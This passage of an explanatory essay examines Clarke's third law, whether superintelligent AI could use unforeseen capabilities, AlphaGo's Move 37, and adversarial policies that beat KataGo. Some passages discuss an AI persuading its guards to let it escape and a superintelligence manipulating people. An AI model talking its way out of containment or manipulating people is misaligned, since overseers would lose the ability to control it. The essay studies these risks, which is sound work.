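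The same difficulty arises when people divide an idea among themselves. Hanson's optimism depends on having enough people as well as enough time. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but a company full of engineers can design one and find out why one crashed. Whether the company understands the airliner depends partly on what "understands" means. For most practical purposes it does, since its engineers can predict what the aircraft will do and repair it when it goes wrong.

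The participant's own solution is to enlarge the mind. He accepts that he might eventually understand anything if somebody slowly added hardware to his brain and it worked so smoothly that he came to think of it as part of himself. But he could not then explain it all to the person he is today, any more than he could explain to himself in kindergarten what the mathematics of symmetry has to do with semiconductors. As a child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a step he had forgotten.

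Deutsch and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch accepts that unaided brains may be too slow or too small, and the participant accepts that a sufficiently improved human might understand anything. They disagree about whether that improved human would still count as human. On either view, Urban's machine would beat people today, because someone who needs twenty years and a new brain to understand its plan could not object in time.

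McGinn, Chomsky and Wolpert disagree with Deutsch about whether some ideas would stay closed to humans whatever tools and however much extra memory they had. Neither side can point to a decisive case, because understanding a difficult idea shows only that this particular idea was open to humans, and failing to understand one may just mean that people need longer. The past is also little help in estimating the odds of another step like the one from chimpanzee to human. As far as anyone knows, language has appeared only once on Earth, which is compatible with its being the last step of its kind or one of many.

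## Clarke's third law and the appearance of magic

Clarke's third law states that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". In the usual illustrations, the baffled observers are people with the same kind of brain as whoever built the device, and they lack only knowledge. The law can therefore hold whether or not some ideas are beyond human understanding.

### Where the law comes from

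Clarke's 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* contained a single "Clarke's Law", which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the French translation then gave the name "Clarke's Second Law" to another remark in the same chapter, that people can discover the limits of the possible only by going a little way past them. The third law appeared in a letter to *Science* on 19 January 1968. Clarke added it in a footnote to the book's 1973 revision, joking that three laws had been enough for Newton.

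Many people date the third law to 1962. Clarke encouraged this himself when he wrote in the foreword to the 1999 edition that he had first set out all three laws in the book (transcribed in Arsov's *Quotes*, 2025). The biologist Jerry Coyne checked the 1962 edition in a library and could not find the third law. Readers of his blog, Why Evolution Is True, traced it to the letter and the footnote (*Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law*, 2014). One reader thought somebody had quoted it by 1965, so an earlier printing may still turn up.

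Clarke's 1968 letter was about UFOs. He wrote that travel between the stars should be fairly simple engineering within two or three centuries of controlled nuclear fusion, and that the real mystery was the absence of genuine UFOs. He based the claim about space travel on "competent extrapolation", not on the third law.

The idea is much older than Clarke's wording. Elizabeth Stanway, in the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* (2025), quotes the 13th-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote that the unlearned take many secrets of art and nature for magic. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a 19th-century engineer passes himself off as a wizard. Twain's readers know how the engineer does his tricks, so they can laugh at the people who don't. Those who make the AI argument ask their listeners to imagine themselves among the people at Arthur's court.

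### A missile in a cornfield

John W. Campbell, the editor who turned down Vinge's story, worked through an example in his magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*. History Scribbler's *No Copying Allowed* (2014) reprints the piece and dates it to October 1948, but May's *Astounding Science Fact* lists it under November. Campbell imagines that a guided missile from the late 1940s lands almost intact in a cornfield in about 1920, and the US Army's experts try to copy it.

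The engine is a ramjet, a tube open at both ends that burns fuel in the air forced in by its own forward motion. It does not work below 250 miles an hour. Campbell says nothing in 1920 could go that fast, so when the experts fill the fuel tank they only get a fire, and they conclude that the tube can't be the engine. They also find tiny devices with three wires that amplify signals. These are transistors, and the experts' copies fail because the germanium needs exactly the right trace of impurity. Some of the cobalt is radioactive, which as far as they know is impossible. In the end they learn to make only one part, a small resistor filled with clay and graphite.

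The missile is less than thirty years ahead of the 1920 scientists, and Campbell stresses that they are first-rate and have good laboratories. None of them calls it magic. They can see what the wings and automatic controls are for, and the physicists work out one radio circuit by going back to Heinrich Hertz's early experiments. They set the rest aside as centuries ahead of its time. Campbell was free to decide how far his experts would get, but he had good reasons for stopping them there, since a captured device does not come with the theories behind it or the factories that made its materials.

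Clarke tried a similar thought experiment, spanning two thousand years, in his 1962 essay, which a website reposted in shortened form as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He thought that Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would all understand a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the workmanship. He thought they would not understand a television or a nuclear reactor, however intelligent they were, because they lacked the necessary concepts.

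Even something simple can seem like magic, as Clarke's best example shows. Suppose you tell a scientist in 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal do nothing while apart, but suddenly release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal when brought together. Clarke's scientist answers, "That's magic, not science." He can point out that energy has to come from somewhere, and that this is more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply.

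The scientist is right that energy has to come from somewhere, and that is true of atomic bombs too. But he wrongly assumes that he knows every place where energy can be stored. A few lessons would correct this, since teenagers now learn about nuclear fission at school. Nobody had imagined the bomb in 1890, just as nobody had imagined the air conditioner in the 11th century, but people in 1890 could have understood the bomb if someone had explained it.

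### What people had already foreseen

Clarke thought that people could anticipate some new technologies. He divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, someone has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. In a *failure of imagination*, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the person doesn't allow that they might exist.

A. W. Bickerton's 1926 argument against shooting a rocket at the Moon was a failure of nerve. He calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, holds fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the plan was basically impossible. But only the payload has to escape, and the fuel can burn close to the ground. His figures mean that each kilogram of payload needs at least ten kilograms of nitroglycerine, and rather more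 when the rocket's weight is included. Clarke adds that rocket pioneers had pointed out years before that other fuels hold more energy than nitroglycerine.

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, which was a failure of imagination. Within decades, astronomers were identifying the elements in stars with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument.

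Only Comte's kind of mistake supports the claim that people can't imagine what is coming. People had already imagined space travel by 1926, since Bickerton was arguing against people who had described how to do it.

Clarke also listed inventions and discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen very long in advance. A second list contains ideas that had been around for hundreds or thousands of years, whether or not anyone had made them work. The examples below come from the version that Arsov transcribes, with the second list split according to what people have since built.

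| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers, carbon dating |
| Expected and since built | Steam engines, cars, submarines, flying machines, telephones, spaceships |
| Expected but not built | Immortality, levitation, teleportation, telepathy, communication with the dead |

Many of the machines that would most astonish a visitor from 1750 are therefore on the expected list. In the 13th century, Roger Bacon described self-propelled chariots, flying machines and devices for walking on the seabed.

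In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Kevin Kelly points out that Clarke relied on his own judgement for the lists and did not search old books for the first mention of each idea. Clarke's judgement is sometimes doubtful. He put nuclear energy on the unexpected list, but H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. In March 1944, only five years after physicists announced the discovery of fission, Campbell's magazine printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made of uranium-235. According to History Scribbler, an army counter-intelligence agent visited Campbell to ask who had leaked the secret. The investigators eventually accepted that anyone with some knowledge of science and a fertile imagination could have worked it out.

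Kelly suggests that people foresee an invention when they can picture it, as they could picture a carriage without a horse, and fail to foresee it when it works by invisible forces. He thinks Clarke sorted the lists by asking whether a past genius would find each item baffling. But people can fail to foresee an invention that a past genius would have understood. Sound recording is on the unexpected list, though Leonardo could probably have understood an early phonograph quickly, since its needle cuts a groove as someone speaks and then follows the groove to play the sound back.

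The expected list consists mostly of effects that people have always wanted, such as flying or talking to somebody far away. The unexpected list has more means and facts of nature, such as transistors and the layers of the upper atmosphere that reflect radio waves. The split is not perfect, because Clarke says that before X-rays even the most daring prophet had never suggested looking inside a living body. Still, people usually wish for an effect long before anyone finds the means. A superintelligence could well use unimagined means to do things that people have feared for centuries, such as poisoning them or turning them against one another. People can sometimes guard against an effect without knowing its cause; for example, a store of grain helps in a famine whether a drought or an unknown fungus caused it.

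In a talk from about 1970, Clarke named two developments that would make any discussion of the future meaningless. One was contact with intelligent aliens, and the other was "ultra-intelligent machines", which he expected by about 2001. Once either happened, he said, "all bets are off." He would probably have agreed with people who now cite his law in arguments about superintelligence, but the law does not prove them right.

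### What follows from the law

Whether a technology seems like magic depends on the observer as well as the technology. A phone would seem magical to a visitor from 1750 but is ordinary to a child today. Velcro City's *No such thing as magic* argues that by "magic" Clarke meant stage magic, which amazes anyone who doesn't know how the performer does it. On this reading, the law describes the experience of not knowing how a technology works.

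It is easy to turn the law around by accident:

- **The law:** if a technology is far enough ahead of what an observer knows, the observer can't tell it from magic.
- **The contrapositive:** if the observer can tell a technology from magic, it is not far enough ahead. This has to be true if the law is.
- **The converse:** if something would look like magic to the observer, a sufficiently advanced technology could do it. This does not follow.

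A well-known joke, which SF Encyclopedia credits to Barry Gehm, is that any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced. This is the contrapositive of Clarke's third law, so it is logically equivalent to it. The converse, that anything indistinguishable from magic is sufficiently advanced technology, does not follow from the law and would make every magical feat that anyone can describe achievable.

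We could show the visitor from 1750 two pairs of phones. With the first, he stands in Virginia and talks to somebody in Paris. This baffles him, but it breaks no law of physics, since a radio signal covers the 6,000 kilometres in about a fiftieth of a second. With the second, he talks to somebody on Mars, who answers without any delay. Mars never comes closer than about 55 million kilometres, and light takes three minutes to travel that far, so these phones would have to send signals faster than light. The visitor can't tell which pair is more remarkable, but a physicist would pick the second, because what physicists have learned about relativity counts against it.

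Faster-than-light signals would conflict with relativity, which has survived a century of tests. The scientist of 1890 may have been just as sure about uranium, but he had only failed to think of a source of energy. Stanway similarly argues in the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* that a new theory must fit old observations as well as explain new ones, and that scientists reject many proposals because existing experiments already show them to be false. She worries that laws like Clarke's make the public too ready to ignore such evidence. Physicists could still be wrong about relativity, but a visitor's amazement is no reason to think they are.

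Clarke's stories of embarrassed experts are also a biased sample. He collected cases in which someone wrongly called something impossible, and books about the future rarely mention the many inventors of perpetual-motion machines whose critics were right. Isaac Asimov proposed a correction in 1977, writing that when the public rallies with great fervour round an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

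### The Aztecs and the guns

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence with "the Aztecs facing down guns". In the passage Transformer quotes, they expect technology "that we didn't understand was allowed by the rules", and say this is what has usually happened when groups with different technology have met.

The Aztecs had human brains but lacked about two centuries of European gunsmithing. The example therefore uses human observers to support the argument's first premise, that observers can fail to foresee a capability. It doesn't support the idea that people would fail to understand the capability afterwards, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need the chimpanzee example for that.

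The Aztecs, or Mexica, also recognised very early that Spanish technology had defeated them, according to the Social Science Library's summary of *Burying the White Gods* (2003), in which the historian Camilla Townsend draws on what the Mexica themselves said about the war. She counts steel armour, horses, ships and navigation equipment as part of that technology, as well as guns. The story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods goes back to Francisco López de Gómara, the chaplain of the Spanish commander Hernando Cortés. Townsend points out that he was one of the first to print it, in 1552, and that he had never been to the Americas.

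Gizmodo's *Technology isn't Magic* objects to Clarke's law because people who can't explain a television still assume they could learn how it works, whereas they think of magic as something they could never do. New devices have sometimes fooled people when cultures met, but usually not for long. Clarke's "indistinguishable" therefore overstates how technology appears to many observers. But people who aren't fooled can still be defeated, as the Mexica were even though they understood their enemy's advantage.

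The comparison leaves out how the stronger side got its weapons. The Spaniards arrived with guns that Europeans had been improving for generations. To use weapons nobody had thought of, a superintelligence would first have to invent and build them in a world that people already occupied.

### "Intelligence is not magic"

Sceptics often object that intelligence is not magic, meaning that a clever machine still has to obey the laws of physics and work with what it has. The LessWrong post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts the point about physics, but argues that people call things magic that are well within physical limits, because other humans already do things that look impossible.

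The author gives five examples of human abilities that can seem like magic. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot view of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of windows. Magnus Carlsen can play ten games of chess at once without seeing a board. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone. The author thinks the last two examples are especially relevant to controlling AI.

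Readers disputed most of these examples. Rainbolt's video shows his best guesses, he credits practice for his skill, and dozens of players are better. Strong chess players already keep positions in their heads, so playing without a board is less difficult for them than it looks. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother ran the cartel and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Robbers surrounded by police may have good reason to give up anyway. Several readers asked whether any of this was due to intelligence rather than practice or money.

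One reader offered Sergey Nechayev, a 19th-century Russian revolutionary, as a better prison example, because he won over his guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. Another replied that the individual feats matter less than their combination, and that a machine with every expert's skill, able to copy itself and work faster than people, would not be an ordinary development. A third objected that this argument assumes most of what the author set out to prove, and asked whether any very smart human had ever acquired several such skills at once.

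The examples show that onlookers are poor judges of what is impossible. They are weaker evidence for unimagined capabilities, because everyone had heard of memorising a view or talking someone into surrendering, and people were surprised only by how well somebody could do it. This may still be enough to worry someone guarding an AI that might try to talk its way out, since a guard prepared for ordinary persuasion could lose to the same kind of persuasion done extraordinarily well.

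### Chaos and experiments

The speed of light is a clear limit that many plans would never come near, but chaos interferes with much more ordinary plans. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so nobody can predict it far ahead without impossibly precise measurements. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue from this in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that some tasks have a "low ceiling", where even unlimited intelligence would do little better than people.

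In the pinball example from AI Impacts, where the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, suppose that the first error is *e* and that predictions become useless once it reaches *D*. The number of bounces anyone can predict is then

log(*D*/*e*) / log 5.

Measuring the ball a million times more precisely makes it possible to predict fewer than nine more bounces (log(1,000,000)/log 5). Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations are similarly limited, and after about ten days do worse than guessing from the local historical climate. They suspect that human brains are partly chaotic too. If so, a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

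Some replies on LessWrong say that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can steer. People can't forecast rain a month ahead, but they can build a roof. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and a skilled manipulator watches how the victim reacts and adjusts. One reader answered that steering takes constant contact, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel out small nudges. Chaos therefore rules out schemes that need a long chain of exact predictions, but it is little obstacle to a plan that would work however the unpredictable events turn out.

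The need for experiments is a more practical obstacle. Many items on Clarke's list of the unexpected began with a result that surprised the experimenters. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895, for example, though nobody had deduced from theory that they must exist. To exploit facts nobody knows yet, an AI would often have to run experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of a cell.

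But people do not always learn everything they could from an experiment. Enrico Fermi fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but few people took notice. Chemists in Berlin showed that she was right in late 1938. A better reasoner might have reached that conclusion four years earlier from published results, though someone would still have had to do the experiment that produced them. How far a superintelligence could get before it needed a laboratory depends on how many such clues remain unnoticed in existing data, which nobody knows.

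### Who answers for the magic

Other critics are more concerned with what happens when people call AI magic than with whether it will do astonishing things. In 2020 the scholars Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford described a pattern they called *enchanted determinism*, in which people consider a system mysterious, even to its makers, yet trust it to find the truth about whatever it measures. One of their cases is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If the program is seen as both inexplicable and superhumanly accurate, it becomes hard to challenge the result or hold anybody responsible for it, even though somebody chose the photographs and labels and decided that the question was worth asking.

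Velcro City similarly accuses technology companies of using Clarke's law to justify whatever they are selling. A light bulb seems to produce light from nothing because the customer doesn't see the power station. Edison understood that a bulb was much easier to sell than a power network. Chatbot users likewise don't see the data centres the chatbot runs on or the people who wrote and labelled its training data.

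Promises about AI can also sound much like older promises about magic. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought minds living in computers might one day bring back the dead, which is close to an item on Clarke's expected list that nobody has achieved. The resemblance is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that a particular prediction is false. People dreamed of flying by magic, for example, for thousands of years before the Wright brothers built an aeroplane.

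The criticism works well against anyone who treats mystery as a sign of power, since a program can be hard to explain and still be bad at its job. But some hard-to-explain programs can be very good at their jobs, so the critics have not shown that AI will never do things nobody foresaw. Some people who expect such surprises also hold the builders responsible. A company that can't foresee what its product will do has more reason not to release it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. According to Transformer, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster of computers more powerful than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

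## Move 37: what AlphaGo did and why it surprised experts

Clarke's third law concerns people who are baffled by a technology because they lack knowledge that others already have. The professionals who watched AlphaGo in March 2016 knew as much about Go as anyone alive, yet many of them mistook Move 37, a good move, for an error.

### Why the move looked wrong

Two players, Black and White, take turns putting stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

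Territory takes fewer stones to enclose near the edge, which serves as part of the fence. Enclosing a square of nine points takes twelve stones in the middle of the board, nine along an edge and six in a corner. Players therefore begin near the corners and edges. They count lines inwards from the edge, and DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* repeats a saying that there is influence on the fourth line, territory on the third and only defeat on the second. *Influence* is the effect of stones on the area around them, which can help a player in later fights.

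Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, played on the fifth line against a white stone on the fourth. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent usually extends along the edge, and the two sides build parallel rows. If the opponent's stone is on the third line, each stone in the opponent's row secures the two points between it and the edge, and the attacker gets a row facing the centre in return. Professionals considered this a fair trade. If the opponent's stone is on the fourth line, each stone secures three points, so the attacker gives away 50% more territory, which most players had learned to regard as too much.

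### Game two

In October 2015, an earlier version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol looked at those games and predicted that he would beat the program 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, he did not account for how much AlphaGo had improved since then by playing against itself.

AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it played Black. Nearly an hour into the game, its human assistant put the 37th stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player commentating in English, copied the move onto his demonstration board and then moved the stone somewhere else, apparently assuming that somebody had entered it wrongly. Some observers suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Fan Hui, who had spent months practising against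 AlphaGo, also found the move odd at first but soon began calling it beautiful.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply by one account and nearly 15 by another. Metz (2016) wrote in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* that the move seemed unconnected to earlier play, since AlphaGo was leaving a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere. AlphaGo won the game and eventually the match, four games to one. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

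Unlike Move 37, an earlier famous computer move in chess was surprising because it seemed human. Blay's *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from the week of the match, describes Deep Blue's 36th move in its second game against Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had set a trap that he expected a machine to fall into. Deep Blue instead played the move a good human player would have chosen, and Kasparov accused IBM of having a person behind the scenes.

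### How the program found it

A computer that could examine every possible continuation would play Go perfectly. But a game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. AlphaGo had to decide which ones to examine. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains how it did so, using parts that she says are mostly familiar to students in her machine-learning class at Cornell:

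1. **Predicting people.** A neural network learned from about 30 million moves that strong players had made on an online Go server. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability, which is its estimate of how likely a strong human is to play there. On its own, this network won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older Go program.
2. **Learning to win.** A copy of the network played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the copy more likely to repeat what it had done if it had won, and less likely if it had lost. The copy then won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi.
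3. **Judging positions.** The improved copy played another 30 million games against itself. A second network, the *value network*, learned to predict the winner of each game from a single position in it.
4. **Searching.** During a match, the program tries out sequences of moves from the current position. The first network suggests moves to try, and the value network estimates who is winning in the positions that result. A faster and cruder program also plays some of those positions out to the end, as a second estimate.

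The program could first depart from human habit in the second step. David Silver and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* (2016) that this step shifts the aim from predicting moves accurately to "the correct goal of winning games".

The fourth step explains how AlphaGo could choose a move that the first network considered very unlikely. Each time the search has to pick a move to try, it picks the one with the highest score on a formula like this:

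*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is how good the move has looked so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It starts at 0 for a move the search has not yet tried. *P* is the first network's estimate of how likely a human is to play the move. *N* is the number of tries the search has made from this position, *n* is how many of those tries were of this move, and *c* is a constant.

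Suppose there are only two moves to consider and *c* is 5. A familiar move has a *P* of 0.5 and is consistently rated 0.1, a slight advantage. An odd move has a *P* of 0.0001. At first, the search tries only the familiar move. But √*N* keeps growing, and after about 50,000 tries the odd move's score reaches 0.112, just above the familiar move's 0.111, so the search tries the odd move for the first time. If the value network rates the resulting position at 0.2, the odd move's score jumps to about 0.26, and the search tries it again. If the rating stays at about 0.2 as the search looks further ahead, nearly all the remaining tries go to the odd move. After roughly another 50,000 tries, the search has tried the odd move more often than the familiar one. AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most, as the demonstration page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* explains, so it plays the odd move.

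The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate how human habit largely determines where the search looks first and has less effect as the program gathers its own estimates of who is winning.

Human players can also misjudge AlphaGo's moves because it maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. In Scientific American's example, AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty. A person who judges a move by how much territory it gains may therefore think AlphaGo is wasting an opportunity.

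No one could have predicted Move 37 from this design, even with a perfect understanding of it. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that training involves several sources of randomness, so a second AlphaGo built exactly the same way might have played a different move.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google announced that Move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure comes from the first network, so it estimates how likely a strong player on that Go server was to choose that point in that position. It does not measure how good the move was, how likely AlphaGo was to play it, or what share of professionals could have understood it.

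People often misdescribe Move 37. AlphaGo's calculation of its odds of winning favoured the move, and only its estimate of the chance that a human would play it was low. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) says the move defied AlphaGo's "own calculation of the odds", and also wrongly places it in the third game.

The estimate is also less extraordinary than it sounds. With 36 stones on the board, at least 325 points were empty. Since the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to one, the average was about 1 in 325, and the network rated Move 37 about thirty times less likely than that. No sensible player would put a stone on most points of a Go board, so many of them would have had very low ratings too. If a hundred points in a typical position each had a rating of 1 in 10,000, a human would choose one of them 1 per cent of the time, or once or twice on average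 in a 150-move game between two people.

Nobody can check the figure directly, because the same position is very unlikely to come up in another game. The commentators' reactions are better evidence that professionals would not have played the move.

### How good the move was

Quartz called Move 37 "pivotal", and in many retellings it is the move that won the game. Blay wrote more cautiously that people were still debating its merits and that it might have been one of several moves that would have worked.

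Analysis by later programs supports Blay. KataGo, a free program that is far stronger than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself, rates Move 37 as very good. But it rates other moves about as highly, and its estimate of who is winning hardly changes over Move 37 and the next few moves. It also rates Lee's reply as good. This evidence comes from Go enthusiasts who ran KataGo on the game, and anyone can repeat the check.

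A program's estimate already assumes good play from both sides, so it drops after a blunder but stays roughly the same after even a brilliant move. The estimate did not drop after Move 37, which shows that the commentators were wrong to suspect a mistake. The move did not decide the game, because there were equally good alternatives.

A recent version of KataGo's network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before doing any search. AlphaGo's first network, trained on human games, gave it 0.01 per cent. This counts against the common idea that AlphaGo found the move by calculating further ahead than any person could. The move doesn't start a sharp fight that a player could work out to the end. The shapes that follow are fairly obvious, but it is hard to judge whether they will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. KataGo's network can often make that judgement without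 search, as a professional can judge more familiar shapes at a glance.

### Lee's move 78

Two games later, Lee won with a move AlphaGo had not predicted. He had already lost the match, and according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, he was about ten points behind in this fourth game, which is usually hopeless at this level. Then he played move 78, which some professionals called "divine", and it turned the game around.

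Google reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move, the same figure it gave for Move 37. Since a human played one of the two moves, it is hard to treat the figure as a sign of something beyond human imagination.

The search formula suggests why the move worked. AlphaGo has to consider its opponent's replies too, but its search rarely explores those that seem very unlikely. It had therefore probably explored little of what would follow move 78, and it responded badly. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said later in 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now answer the move correctly and keep its lead. So move 78 seems to have won because AlphaGo mishandled it, even though a good answer existed. Finding a move that a much stronger opponent mishandles was still remarkable.

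*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how consistently language models evaluate chess positions, cites this game as an example of a system that was stronger overall but failed after an unexpected move. The two moves show that the stronger and weaker players can each surprise the other. A stronger player can overlook a weaker one's best idea, particularly if it has learned to dismiss that idea.

### What kind of surprise it was

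Nobody predicted Move 37, and most professionals arguably had not imagined it either. They knew about shoulder hits and could have listed this one among the possible moves, but hardly any of them would have thought a shoulder hit could be good there. The move was still intelligible to experts, since Fan Hui came to admire it during the game. Nobody can fully justify it in words, but the same is true of many moves that professionals choose by feel.

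Google concluded that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "have been trained not to play or would not consider", and expected similar programs to do the same in other fields. The first claim is well supported. People had studied Go for more than 2,500 years and still shared habits that kept them from playing some good moves. A program that learns from the results of games can discover such moves, even if it began by copying people.

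But the conditions that made this possible are unusual. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play one very quickly. AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million games. A person playing one game a day would need about 82,000 years to play that many. An agent trying to invent a weapon or a medicine would often have to run slow experiments instead.

Move 37 introduced no new kind of action. AlphaGo could only put a stone on an empty point or pass, like any other player. Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner is different because people in the 11th century had no list of possible devices that included it.

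People who use Move 37 as a warning infer that experts must miss even more in the wider world than on a Go board. This is a reasonable inference about people, but it is little evidence of how easily a machine would find what experts miss. The open world has more undiscovered options than Go, but each one is slower and more expensive to test. A machine would find them more easily if it could simulate the relevant part of the world accurately, as it often can in mathematics but only sometimes can in biology.

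The record since 2016 fits this picture. Dean describes how AlphaGo's successors needed less and less help from people. One, MuZero, learned to play Atari video games without anyone giving it the rules. Its approach also improved video compression at YouTube by about 4 per cent, and DeepMind's specialised programs for tasks such as sorting data and laying out computer chips brought gains of 5 to 30 per cent. Some of these programs found methods that no person had thought of, but people had already defined the problems, and a computer could score each attempt.

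Nielsen, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, gave a similar warning soon after the match. He thought AlphaGo was important because it had captured something like a good player's intuition about a position. But people use "intuition" for many different mental activities, and he called it a fallacy to conclude that a program with one sort would soon have the others. AI systems have since acquired many abilities that AlphaGo lacked, but we know this from what those systems can do, and Move 37 adds little to that evidence.

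### Superhuman programs that lose to beginners' tricks

Researchers have since found a serious weakness in programs much stronger than AlphaGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of these programs. They rewarded the opponent only for beating that copy, so it did not need to become good at Go in general. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

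The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game, and often its estimate collapses only one move before the capture. Thinking longer helps, but not enough to solve the problem:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the opponent wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already well above the best humans) | 97 per cent |
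| 1,000,000 | 82 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | 72 per cent |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Although the opponent beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, it is otherwise so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying the opponent's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

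KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then stopped winning, but after further training that opponent won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and some stronger defences.

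| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games a newly trained attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| About a year of practice with ring positions in total | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| About 17 months of practice, with examples of newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| The same nine rounds, against an attacker from outside them | 512 | 81 per cent |

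Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to defend against. Another attack led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it too lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play, the method that freed Go programs from human habits, also causes these weaknesses, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

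These results undermine the assumption that an agent far better than humans on average must be better in every situation. They do not show that people could count on finding such a flaw in a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play against a copy that never changed. People had used KataGo for years, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before a computer search found it. This makes the ring attack a better example than Move 37 of a machine finding a winning strategy that people had overlooked, and people could understand and copy it.

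### The tenth anniversary

Looking back at the match in 2026, Dean broadly agreed with a DeepMind engineer who said in a documentary that AlphaGo was "a very, very simple program". She meant that it combined existing methods at a very large scale with careful engineering. In a July lecture, which the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), Lee said that AI has overwhelming ability in limited areas, while people set the direction.

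That month the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, starting each with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by four and a half points, and won the third. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier by using the ring trick, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it.

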